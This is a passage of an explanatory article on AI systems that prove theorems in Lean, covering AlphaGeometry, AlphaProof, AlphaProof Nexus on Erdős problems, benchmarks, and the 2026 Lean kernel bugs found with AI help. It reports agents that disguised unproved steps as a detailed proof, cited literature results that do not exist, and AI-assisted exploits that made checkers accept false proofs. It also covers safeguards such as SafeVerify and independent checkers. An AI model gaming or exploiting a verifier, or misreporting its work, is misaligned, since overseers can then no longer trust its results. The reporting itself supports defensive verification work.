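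Newer systems give the model more to do, and their results depend heavily on its quality. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has a general language model plan geometry proofs in Lean and call outside algebra programs for the calculations. Switching from the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, with nothing else changed, raised the number of theorems proved from 67 to 145 out of 200. With DeepSeek on a slightly larger set, removing the algebra programs cut the number proved from 73 to 29.

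### What the geometry language leaves out

AlphaGeometry's first language could express 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The second version covers 88%, partly because it can describe moving points and sums of angles or distances. It still cannot express inequalities, three-dimensional problems, or problems about n points for arbitrary n. Two of the problems that AlphaGeometry 2 failed to solve call for advanced techniques, such as inversion in a circle, that the deduction engine's rules do not include.

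Each problem also has to be translated into AlphaGeometry's formal language. For AlphaGeometry 2, Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 IMO problems that the language can express, and at the 2025 olympiad the system solved the geometry problem from its English text in 20 seconds. But *NL2AGBench* (2026) describes translation as a key bottleneck.

A translation can also weaken a problem by accident. A 2004 olympiad problem requires a proof that a point P lies between B and C. The version AlphaGeometry received requires only a proof that P lies on the line through B and C. AlphaGeometry proved this and found that one of the premises was unnecessary, but it did not prove that P lies between the two points.

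### Trusting the engine or trusting a kernel

A Lean proof has to pass a small kernel that contains no geometry-specific rules. AlphaGeometry has no such kernel, so trusting its proofs means trusting the whole engine: every geometric rule, the algebra code and the program that draws the figure. *Euclean* (2026), which describes a system for translating geometry problems into Lean, criticizes special-purpose languages because their custom code has had much less scrutiny than a mature proof assistant.

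Duan and colleagues found an error in AlphaGeometry's published proof for a 2020 olympiad problem. Step 9 is valid only if the points M, N and E lie on one line, and the proof never establishes that they do. They therefore credit AlphaGeometry with 24 problems instead of 25, and had an IMO gold medallist check the proofs from their own system, HAGeo, by hand.

The engine takes some facts directly from a drawing, so readers have to trust that drawing. Many rules hold only if certain points are distinct or two triangles have the same orientation, and the engine checks these conditions numerically in a figure with particular coordinates. AlphaGeometry 2 lists the checks in its proofs, so readers can see them, but checking one drawing doesn't prove that a condition holds in every figure the problem allows.

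AlphaGeometry's angles have a direction, so a correct rule can look false to someone who reads them as ordinary angles. *Synthesizing Multimodal Geometry Datasets from Scratch and Enabling Visual Alignment* (2026) lists a rule for a descendant of AlphaGeometry that puts A, B, P and Q on one circle if the angles APB and AQB are equal. This would be wrong for ordinary angles, because reflecting P across line AB gives a point Q with an equal angle, but the four points usually form a kite that fits on no circle. Reflection reverses the angle's direction, so the rule does not apply to such a kite.

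MechGeo moves all of this into Lean. An outside algebra program may find the multipliers that turn the premises into the conclusion, such as the −y in the isosceles example, but Lean's kernel checks the resulting identity. Shen and colleagues used this method to prove 44 IMO geometry problems in Lean, including one from 2026.

The formal statement is still part of the trusted base, and the work in Lean showed how easily people get it wrong. Of 43 older IMO problems that MechGeo translated, 14 became false statements, which the system disproved with explicit counterexamples. In one, the translation of "ABCD is a parallelogram" allowed all four corners to lie on a single line. Experts added the missing conditions, and MechGeo then proved all 14. Three experts had judged 157 of the full set of 200 translations faithful by majority vote, but MechGeo found counterexamples to 22 of those.

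## AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus, which learn and search with Lean

Google DeepMind developed AlphaProof over the same period as AlphaGeometry, but for other kinds of mathematics. AlphaGeometry's language model only adds points to a figure, and an engine written for geometry does all the deduction. AlphaProof has no such engine, and a neural network proposes every step of a proof in Lean. Lean checks each step, and the network then trains on the proofs that worked. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. AlphaProof Nexus, which followed in May 2026, uses a general-purpose language model for most of the work and has proved previously open conjectures.

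### Training on 80 million statements

AlphaProof learns by reinforcement learning, like the network that selects clauses for Vampire, so it needs a huge number of practice problems. Because few existed in Lean, Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes a starting collection of about one million problems. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) puts the number of formal statements at 80 million, about 80 for each original problem.

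Many of these translations are presumably wrong, but that does little harm in training. If the translator omits the condition that a number is positive, the result is a different statement, which may be false, but Lean can still check a proof of it or of its negation. AlphaProof tries to disprove the statement in half of its training attempts. A wrong translation matters when someone wants the answer to the original problem, so people translated the 2024 olympiad problems by hand.

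### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

The network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a current language model. According to the technical supplement by Hubert and colleagues, it trained first on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and then on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing the state of a proof with the tactic that comes next. Given a goal and its hypotheses, the network suggests tactics and estimates how far the goal is from a complete proof.

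AlphaProof starts from the theorem and has Lean run a few of the suggested tactics. Lean rejects some with an error. Each of the others either closes the goal or leaves new ones. The search usually continues from the goals that look most promising, but sometimes from those it has rarely tried. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, chose its moves in chess, shogi and Go in much the same way.

A tactic can split one problem into several, unlike a move in chess. Suppose the theorem about the slippery road had the conclusion "the road is wet and slippery". The tactic `constructor` would replace this goal with two, `wet` and `slippery`, and both would need proofs. AlphaProof needs only one of the tactics it tries on a goal to work, but it has to prove every goal that tactic leaves. The search tree records whether each branching is a choice between tactics or a split into goals.

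The network earns a reward when no goals remain, which means the proof is complete. It then trains on the tactics in that proof, so it becomes more likely to suggest them in similar situations. Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to grade them. Barring a bug in Lean, the network can't earn a reward for an argument that merely sounds right, which is a common problem when a person or another model does the grading.

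Practice is most useful on problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless, so the training program adjusts how much effort it spends on each statement. It starts with 250 search steps on a new statement and allows 17% more after each failure, up to a limit of 16,000, which it reaches after about 27 failures. It gives statements that AlphaProof has fully proved a thousandth of the weight of those it classes as interesting, and it drops disproved statements.

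Some of the resulting proofs are very short. One problem from the 2020 olympiad concerns four real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1, and the task is to show that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof has two steps. The first applies a theorem from Mathlib, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, to show that aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². This removes the variable exponents. The second calls `nlinarith`, an automated tactic for inequalities, with a few hints about which expressions to multiply together, which completes the proof.

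Other proofs are nearly unreadable because AlphaProof is rewarded only for correctness. Its proof about an integral from a 2016 student competition includes, midway through, a case in which there are no real numbers. Lean accepts this unnecessary step because the case is easy to rule out.

### Practice on variants of a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to learn after its main training. It generates millions of variants of the problem, tries to prove or disprove them, and trains on its successes until it can prove the original. For the inequality above, a variant might have three numbers instead of four, or a weaker bound. Hubert and colleagues call this method test-time reinforcement learning. It produces a network that specializes in one problem, and it requires an enormous amount of computation.

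The supplement by Hubert and colleagues gives success rates on past olympiad problems in Lean. A TPU is a Google chip for running neural networks, and 50 TPU-days could mean one chip running for 50 days or 50 chips running for one day.

| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search only, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
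| With variants, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| With variants, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The results in the third row took a hundred times as much computing as those in the second, so the table does not separate the effect of the variants from the effect of longer computation. Combinatorics remained hard at every compute level.

### The 2024 olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, two in algebra and one in number theory. The two it did not solve were in combinatorics. One of the three it solved was the hardest problem of the competition, solved by only five of the 609 contestants. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, AlphaProof generated candidate answers and tried to prove or disprove each one.

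AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version. Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point below gold. The comparison with human contestants favors the systems, though, because they took up to three days on some problems, according to Google DeepMind, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each.

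### A Lean file with a gap in it

AlphaProof Nexus is a framework for building agents, meaning language models that work through a long task with the help of tools. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, used it on open research problems. The user supplies a Lean file in which `sorry` stands in for the missing proof. In slightly simplified form, the file for one problem looks like this:

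```
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
-- room for new definitions and lemmas
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

theorem erdos_125 :
    answer(
      -- EVOLVE-VALUE-START
      default
      -- EVOLVE-VALUE-END
    ) ↔ 0 < lowerDensity (A + B) := by
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
  sorry
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

The agent may edit only the text between the markers, so it can't make the theorem easier. It can add lemmas at the top, replace `default` with `True` or `False` to answer the question, and replace `sorry` with a proof. A separate program, SafeVerify, compares the finished proof with the original statement and rejects it if the agent has added an axiom.

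The simplest agent consists of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a tool for replacing one passage of the file with another, and Lean. Gemini edits the file and revises it in response to Lean's error messages, as the model did in the Galois experiment. Tsoukalas and colleagues call each such conversation an episode. If the file still contains a `sorry` at the end of an episode, Gemini adds a comment recording what it learned. The next episode starts with only the file, not the earlier conversation. Several copies of the agent can work independently, and all of them stop when one finds a proof.

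Tsoukalas and colleagues also built three agents with more elaborate designs. In one, Gemini can send any gap in the proof to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. A disproof is useful because it shows Gemini that the lemma it was using is false. AlphaProof runs in its lower-compute mode, without training on variants of the problem. On the problem in the file above, AlphaProof closed every gap but one. Gemini broke that gap into three simpler lemmas, and AlphaProof proved all three.

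Another agent keeps a shared collection of unfinished proofs and lets many copies of Gemini build on each other's work, in imitation of evolution. Evolution needs some measure of fitness, and this is hard to define for proofs, because Lean either accepts a proof or does not. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore compares seven unfinished proofs at a time and ranks them by how promising they look. These rankings give each proof a rating like a chess player's. The agent picks the next one to work on from the 64 with the highest ratings, using the formula

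score = q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1),

where q is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is how often the agent has already picked this proof, and V is the total number of picks. After 100 picks, the second term is 2 for a proof that the agent has never picked and 0.2 for one it has picked nine times, so every new arrival in the top 64 soon gets a turn.

The full agent has both additions, AlphaProof and the shared collection. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose it for the main experiment because of its results in earlier tests on competition problems.

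### Nine Erdős problems

A public website lists more than 1,200 questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left open. Volunteers had written Lean statements for 353 of them when the experiment began in February 2026. The full agent worked on all 353, for up to 3,000 episodes each, and proved nine, or 2.5%. Model costs were a few hundred dollars per solved problem, excluding the cost of attempting the 344 it didn't solve.

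The problem in the file above, number 125, dates from 1996. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, which begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9. Let B be the corresponding set for base 4, which begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16. The problem is to determine whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B always make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, however large N gets.

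The agent proved that they do not. Its argument uses a power of 3 and a power of 4 that are both close to some number M, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. Cutting off the last five base-3 digits of a number a from A removes less than about M/2, because those digits are all 0 or 1. Cutting off the last four base-4 digits of a number b from B removes less than about M/3 for the same reason. The total removed is at most about 5M/6, and the rest of a + b is roughly M times a smaller sum of a number from A and a number from B.

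The number line can be divided into stretches of length M, numbered in order. If a stretch's number is not one of the sums, the stretch contains almost no sums. In every other stretch, at least about one sixth of the numbers are not sums. The share of sums among the numbers up to M × N is therefore about 5/6 of the share up to N. Because the two powers are never equal, the agent's proof uses the safer factor 0.99 and relies on a theorem that there are always larger powers of 3 and 4 with a ratio as close to 1 as needed. Repeating the step drives the share towards zero.

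A shorter proof settles a variant of problem 138. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to N in red and blue contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. The question was whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. The agent showed that the gap is at least k.

To see why, take a colouring of the numbers below W(k) that has no run of k equally spaced numbers of one colour, and extend it by k more numbers, one at a time. Give each new number a colour that does not complete a run of k + 1. This could fail only if the next number, n, would complete both a red run with spacing r and a blue run with spacing s. Since the original colouring has no run of k, each of these runs must include at least one new number before n, so r and s are both less than k. But then n − rs, which is s steps back along the red run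 and r steps back along the blue one, would have to be both red and blue. The extension therefore always succeeds, and W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k.

The nine theorems cover only seven numbered problems, and two of the theorems are variants of the main question. Two others are parts of problem 12, which dates from 1970, and the second part implies the first. After Tsoukalas and colleagues published the proofs of problem 12, somebody noticed that a small change to a construction in the original paper would also have worked. Problem 846 also follows from an existing argument, and an internal OpenAI model had solved it independently. Several of the problems were probably easier than their age suggests, although nobody had solved them.

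The agent also contributed to research outside the list. In optimization, Tsoukalas and colleagues let the agent change the step sizes of a known algorithm, and it found new step sizes and proved that the algorithm converges faster with them. In algebraic geometry, it settled a question that had been open for about fifteen years.

### The basic agent solved all nine as well

After the main experiment, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran all four agents on the nine solved problems. The basic agent, with only Gemini and Lean, solved all nine, though not in every attempt. On problems 125 and 138, the full agent was two to five times cheaper than the agents without a shared collection. On the other seven, it cost roughly twice as much, because its additional components cost money even when a problem doesn't need them.

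The shared collection helps only if many copies of Gemini use it at the same time. With a single copy, the full agent did worse than the basic one.

The choice of language model mattered far more than any of this. When Tsoukalas and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller Gemini models, the basic agent solved none of the nine problems. AlphaProof without a language model to plan the proof also solved none, even with about 64 TPU-hours per problem. Simple agents had done poorly on competition problems when the researchers were planning the experiment, and they attribute the improvement since then to better language models and the feedback from Lean.

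An important limitation is that the full agent had already solved all nine problems in the comparison. Tsoukalas and colleagues did not report running the basic agent on the other 344, and it might have solved some that the full agent missed. It is also hard to conclude much about costs from nine problems, especially since the cost of solving the same problem varied widely between runs.

### How the failed attempts went wrong

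Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the highest-rated unfinished proofs for a sample of the unsolved problems and found two common faults. In one, the agent put the entire difficulty into a single lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left it unproved with a `sorry`. The rest of the file looked like a detailed proof. Instructions not to do this had no effect.

In other files, the agent left a lemma unproved and remarked that it was a known result from the literature, but people who looked up these results found that they did not exist. A referee might well accept such a plausible citation in an ordinary paper, but in Lean the lemma still has a `sorry`, so the file does not count as a proof.

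### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean offers no such protection against a faulty statement, but a strong prover can help people find one. Problem 741 concerns a set A for which the sums of two members of A have "positive density". The question is whether A can always be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The Lean version used natural density, which is the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set. For some sets this share does not approach a limit, so they have no natural density.

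The agent disproved this version. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, then pointed out that Erdős probably meant upper density, which is the highest level the share keeps returning to and so exists for every set. With that correction the answer became yes, and the agent proved it. Problem 125 needed a similar correction.

Sometimes a statement that looks faithful differs from what its author meant. The agent solved the real-valued case of a problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green, who replied that the interesting case was complex-valued functions. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample for that case, and the agent proved that it works.

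The risk is greater when a model writes the statements. In a second experiment, Tsoukalas and colleagues used conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini chose 500 from a collection of 2,649 and translated them into Lean, and 492 remained after a software upgrade. As a safeguard, the agent first had to prove "test lemmas", which state that the Lean definition gives the right first few terms of the sequence.

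One of these sequences counts the nonempty subsets of the numbers from 1 to n whose average is a whole number. It begins 1, 2, 5. For n = 3, the five subsets are {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. If the translator had also counted the empty set, the definition would give 2, 3, 6 and the test lemmas would be false. The agent would be unable to prove them, which would reveal the mistake before anyone relied on the result.

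Test lemmas check the definition of the sequence but not the wording of the conjecture about it, so people still had to read the statements. The final count of 44 conjectures, or 9%, includes only those that a manual review found to be correctly translated and previously unproved. Probably few mathematicians had tried to prove them. For the sequence above, guessing the formula, which a person had already done, may have been harder than proving it.

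### Gold medals without a prover

Gemini and OpenAI models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with solutions in ordinary language, doing better than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had a year earlier. Language models have since solved research problems in the same way. Tsoukalas and colleagues mention several Erdős problems, including number 1196, which people solved in 2026 with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A theorem prover therefore appears to be unnecessary for finding proofs.

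Tsoukalas and colleagues believe that Lean's error messages help keep the model's reasoning on track. This is plausible, but all four of their agents used Lean. Without a comparison against the same model working in ordinary language, their results don't show whether Lean made the model better at mathematics or only caught its mistakes.

The case for using Lean is that it can check far more proofs than people can. Human judges could grade the 2025 solutions because there were only six problems, all with known solutions. The Erdős experiment allowed up to 3,000 episodes for each of 353 problems, or up to about a million in total. Lean checked the results automatically, so people had to read only the statements of the few theorems it accepted.

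This argument applies equally whether a model searches for the proof in Lean from the start or finds one in ordinary language and translates it afterwards. Before Nexus, research on formal proofs by AI had mostly taken the second approach. By working in Lean throughout, the agent discovers an error before building on it. An unfinished attempt is also more useful to a mathematician, who can concentrate on the remaining gaps and trust the rest. But the agent can work easily only in areas that Mathlib covers well. Its successes were mostly in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, and a problem that requires extensive new theory would be a poor fit.

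### Benchmarks that provers have exhausted

For several years, researchers measured Lean provers mainly on two collections of competition problems. The older one, miniF2F, has 488 problems, mostly at high-school level, and half of them are for testing. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved nearly all of them in 2025, so researchers can no longer use miniF2F to tell the best systems apart.

PutnamBench is a harder benchmark, with 672 Lean problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, where the median score is usually zero. When the benchmark appeared in July 2024, Tsoukalas (2024) announced on the Lean forum that existing methods had solved one of the 640 Lean problems it then had. By September 2025, Hilbert, which combines a general language model with a specialized prover, had solved 462, according to Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September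 2025*. AlphaProof reached 56.1% with 500 TPU-days per problem, according to Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*.

In August 2026, Aleph Prover, from the company Logical Intelligence, solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench. *Aleph prover* (Logical Intelligence, 2026) gives an average cost of $74 per problem, including failed attempts, and a maximum of $1,469. The longest proof was 7,598 lines. Aleph also found that 28 of the Lean statements, about 4%, did not match the English problems, even though the benchmark's creators had cross-checked it and researchers had used it for two years. The maintainers of PutnamBench accepted all 28 corrections.

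Some problems are also easier in Lean than on the exam. In one 2016 problem, students had to find the value of an integral, but the Lean statement that AlphaProof proved includes the answer, 3π/8.

A model that gets a perfect score on old competition problems may have seen published solutions during training. The company Axiom reduced this risk in December 2025 by giving its AxiomProver the new Putnam problems on the day of the exam. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver proved all twelve in Lean, eight within the exam time and the other four over the following days.

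Scores from different years are hard to compare. Older provers wrote complete proofs without feedback, and researchers counted how often at least one of k attempts was correct. In a forum thread, Xue and Zhu (2026) discuss how this measure has lost its meaning, since a model can now compile a proof, read the errors and revise it any number of times before submitting. Cost per problem is a more useful measure for such systems. Even simple systems do well by older standards. The best of the deliberately simple agents in G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025) found 213 PutnamBench proofs, enough for third place at the time.

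Newer benchmarks use university and research mathematics. ProofBench has 100 problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes ProofBench results, notes that the problems are private, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. Lean hosts another benchmark, lean-eval, which consists mostly of theorems that mathematicians have proved on paper but that are difficult to prove in Lean. Its organizers hoped that publicly available models would be unable to solve most of the problems at launch. Axiom's prover ranks first on Lean's leaderboard, with 264 problems solved, including the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, which mathematicians proved only in 2025.

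## The Lean kernel bugs of 2026 and the verified checkers that followed

AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus rely on Lean to reject every wrong proof. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying a checker for Lean, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its release history. In the summer of 2026, people began using AI models to look for bugs in its successor, Lean 4, and found several within weeks.

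### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the open problem about halving even numbers and tripling odd ones. The file, which Kumar had produced with AI assistance, exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, so the conjecture remained open. The file contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean and nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

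Kumar does not seem to have expected anyone to believe the result. The LessWrong forum post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes it as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company. The company uses Candle, a different proof checker that Kumar co-wrote. Reviewers of the file, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating.

Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later, as de Moura recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

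`False` is Lean's name for a proposition that has no proof, and a checker that accepts a proof of it will accept a proof of anything. To see why, suppose someone has proved both "it is raining" and "it is not raining". The first implies "it is raining or 2 equals 3", because an "or" statement needs only one true part. But it is not raining, so 2 must equal 3. The same two steps prove any other statement, so Kumar could just as easily have "proved" the Collatz conjecture.

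Older Lean proofs that never use the faulty part of the kernel are unaffected, and anyone can recheck old proofs with the corrected version.

### The missing check

The bug was in the code for inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Lean users define most new kinds of object this way, and the kernel has to be strict about which definitions it allows.

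Lean rejects the definition of a type T that has one member for every proof that T is empty, because it leads to a contradiction. If T had a member, there would be a proof that T is empty, so T must be empty. But this argument is itself a proof that T is empty, which gives T a member. Bertrand Russell found a similar paradox in 1901, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Hales explains that type theory makes such definitions a syntax error.

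The July bug involved nested inductive types, in which the new type appears inside another one. Here is a harmless example:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A tree is a node with a list of smaller trees below it. To handle this definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, a list that holds only trees, and works with the two types together. Some types have parameters that are not used to build their members. The kernel dropped these parameters when it generated the auxiliary type, so it never checked them. An invalid expression used as one of these parameters could lead the kernel to accept a proof of `False`.

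Writing such a definition in ordinary source code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that translates source code for the kernel checks the parameters. An attacker had to use metaprogramming (writing a program that generates Lean declarations) to send the faulty declaration straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura considers this misguided because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel itself has to catch the error.

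Comparator, the tool the Lean manual recommends for AI-written proofs, did not prevent the attack, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release notes for the fix. The kernel that comparator relied on had the same bug.

Nanoda did check the parameters that Lean missed, but it had an unrelated bug. It failed to check the name of a type when a proof extracts one component of a larger object. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and a fix was available a week before the Lean bug became known. Kumar's file passed the older version of nanoda, which wrongly accepted the expression that Lean never inspected.

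Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, hypothesizes that models had just become strong enough to find the Lean bug.

### More bugs in August and September

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The AI found more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. More fixes came on August 21, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes what had gone wrong.

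One problem came from a shortcut in how the kernel decides whether two expressions are equal by definition, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. The procedure is reliable when it finds two expressions equal, but it sometimes misses an equality. The kernel runs this check constantly, so it saved time by storing the matches it found and linking them, so that if a matched b and b matched c, it treated a and c as a match too. The result of a check could therefore depend on which checks had run before it. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different proofs of `False`, and nanoda rejected both.

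In another bug, the kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition sometimes returned "no" when it should have reported an error. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, so two separately written programs can fail on the same input even when both are up to date.

Other faults were in the software underneath the kernel. Lean counts the references to each object in memory to determine when to delete it. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could overflow this count, corrupt the memory and obtain a proof of `False`. This bug did not affect Nanoda, which does not run on Lean's runtime. Older versions of GMP, the library that Lean uses for arithmetic with very large numbers, also gave wrong results in rare cases.

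In September, the security company Trail of Bits published what looked like a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The company had found the bug behind it while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a string, and the kernel itself was sound. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so a wrong result can lead Lean to accept a false theorem. Readers can detect proofs that do this with `#print axioms`, because relying on the compiler adds an axiom to the list.

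Other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs. Paulson acknowledges some in Isabelle and traces several in Rocq to how its kernel handles pattern matching in recursive functions.

### How much belongs in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, concludes from all this that a kernel should not have inductive types built in. *What is the kernel?*, by ammkrn, explains that Lean's kernel not only compares expressions and works out their types, but also checks the definitions of inductive types and generates the rules for reasoning about them. Set theory and simple type theory start from a few principles, from which the developers of a proof assistant can derive inductive types and recursive functions. A mistake in the derivation then can't lead to a contradiction, because the small kernel still checks every step. Paulson quotes Russell's remark that postulating what we want has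 the advantages of "theft over honest toil", and admits that deriving it instead is like breaking rocks.

Paulson also sees little point in storing proof terms, which take up a lot of memory. Their defenders say that a second program can check them independently, but when Paulson wrote on July 30, 2026, he knew of no case where such a program had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Nanoda, one of these programs, had just missed such an error. Paulson compares proof terms to a spare car that you tow everywhere in case yours breaks down, and that turns out not to work either.

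Two days later, de Moura defended them on the grounds that a proof term is only data, so a checker can examine it in a separate process, out of reach of the code that produced it. Paulson's preferred design instead relies on the programming language to protect the kernel from other code running alongside it.

The August bugs weaken Paulson's case against proof terms. Nanoda caught all the mistakes in the first batch and both exploits of the shortcut, and it could do so only because Lean exports its proofs. But these were deliberate attacks, and Paulson may still be right that no second checker has caught an accidental error.

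Paulson's complaint about the size of the kernel is harder to answer, since the July bug was in the code for inductive types. Lean's developers are partly acting on it. Arthur Adjedj is working on a plan to simplify the kernel, and Breitner wrote a tool called lean-inductive-models that builds any inductive type from a few basic types, such as pairs and the natural numbers, and proves that the result obeys the expected rules. This is very close to the work Paulson recommends, except that Lean's kernel still accepts inductive types directly and the tool serves as an extra check. The tool also rejects both exploits of the shortcut.

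### A checker with a consistency proof

By December 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of Lean checkers, had 36 entries. More checkers make a shared mistake less likely, but some of them are closely related. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is a version of the official kernel rewritten in Lean. *Lean-for-Lean*, its entry in the Lean package index Reservoir, warns that it probably has some of the same bugs, and it did have the July bug. Carneiro is also proving lean4lean correct, a multi-year project. That proof had not yet reached inductive types, and de Moura thinks finishing it would have exposed the bug.

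Breitner wanted a faster approach and, on July 30, asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory.

The idea is to read every Lean expression as a set or a member of one. Types and propositions both become sets, and a proposition's set has a member exactly when the proposition is true. In the theorem `road` from the first section, hypothesis `c` becomes a member of the set for `rain`, and hypothesis `a` becomes a function from that set to the set for `wet`. Applying the function to the member gives a member of the set for `wet`, so the road is wet. `False` becomes the empty set, so it has no proof, since a proof would have to be a member of that set.

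Breitner's first checker wrote out a set-theoretic proof for every step. For example, when it simplified one expression to another, it also proved that both stood for the same set. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner gave it up after a few weeks.

It takes much less work to prove once, for all possible inputs, that the checking algorithm is correct. Con-leche, which de Moura announced in October, is the first checker for Lean that is written in Lean and has a proof of consistency. Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The theorem is that every collection of declarations con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that interpreting expressions as sets works for every declaration in the collection.

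The proof does not slow the checker down. On Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. It can check the entire library, which is good evidence that no theorem in Mathlib was accepted only because of one of the kernel bugs.

Lean now comes with four checkers besides the official kernel, and a single command, `lake check --paranoid`, runs them all.

| Checker | Language | Origin | Proof of consistency |
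|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Lean's developers | none |
| nanoda | Rust | written separately by Bailey | none |
| lean4lean | Lean | Carneiro's port of the official kernel | in progress |
| con-leche | Lean | Claude, supervised by Breitner | complete |
| con-ron | Rust | AI translation of con-leche | through a proof that it follows con-leche's algorithm |

### What the consistency proof assumes

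Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A proof in Lean that Lean's logic is consistent therefore has to assume something extra, and con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Carneiro's model, which the proof follows, uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach by the usual ways of making bigger sets from smaller ones.

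That is a fairly modest assumption by the standards of mathematical logic. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates set theory into a type theory like Lean's and a version of that type theory back into set theory. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) make the connection more exact in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, showing that Lean's logic and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Collatz conjecture is one such statement, so a genuine proof of it in Lean would guarantee a proof in that set theory. A contradiction in Lean's logic would also mean a contradiction in that set theory.

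The compiler is a more practical worry, because the consistency proof does not cover Lean's compiler, runtime or library for large numbers. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. If a bug in Lean's compiler lets a false proof get past con-leche, Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. Both checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Con-ron offers less protection against a mistake in the consistency proof, because it depends on the same proof.

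There is also a circle. The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and bugs in the official kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. In principle the proof could be wrong and have passed only because of a bug that nobody has found yet. It would be a strange accident for an honest proof to hit such a bug, given that people had to construct the known exploits with care. A dishonest proof is conceivable, since Claude wrote it, but it would have had to get past Breitner. Anyone who is still worried can run the proof through nanoda. (Con-leche's own verdict on it would be worth little, because a faulty checker might well approve a faulty proof about itself.)

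If the consistency proof turned out to be wrong, con-leche would behave the same but would be an unverified checker, like nanoda, and a false theorem would still have to pass the other checkers. The circularity therefore seems a minor concern, though people still have to read the consistency theorem and its definitions.

### Whether models cheat without being asked

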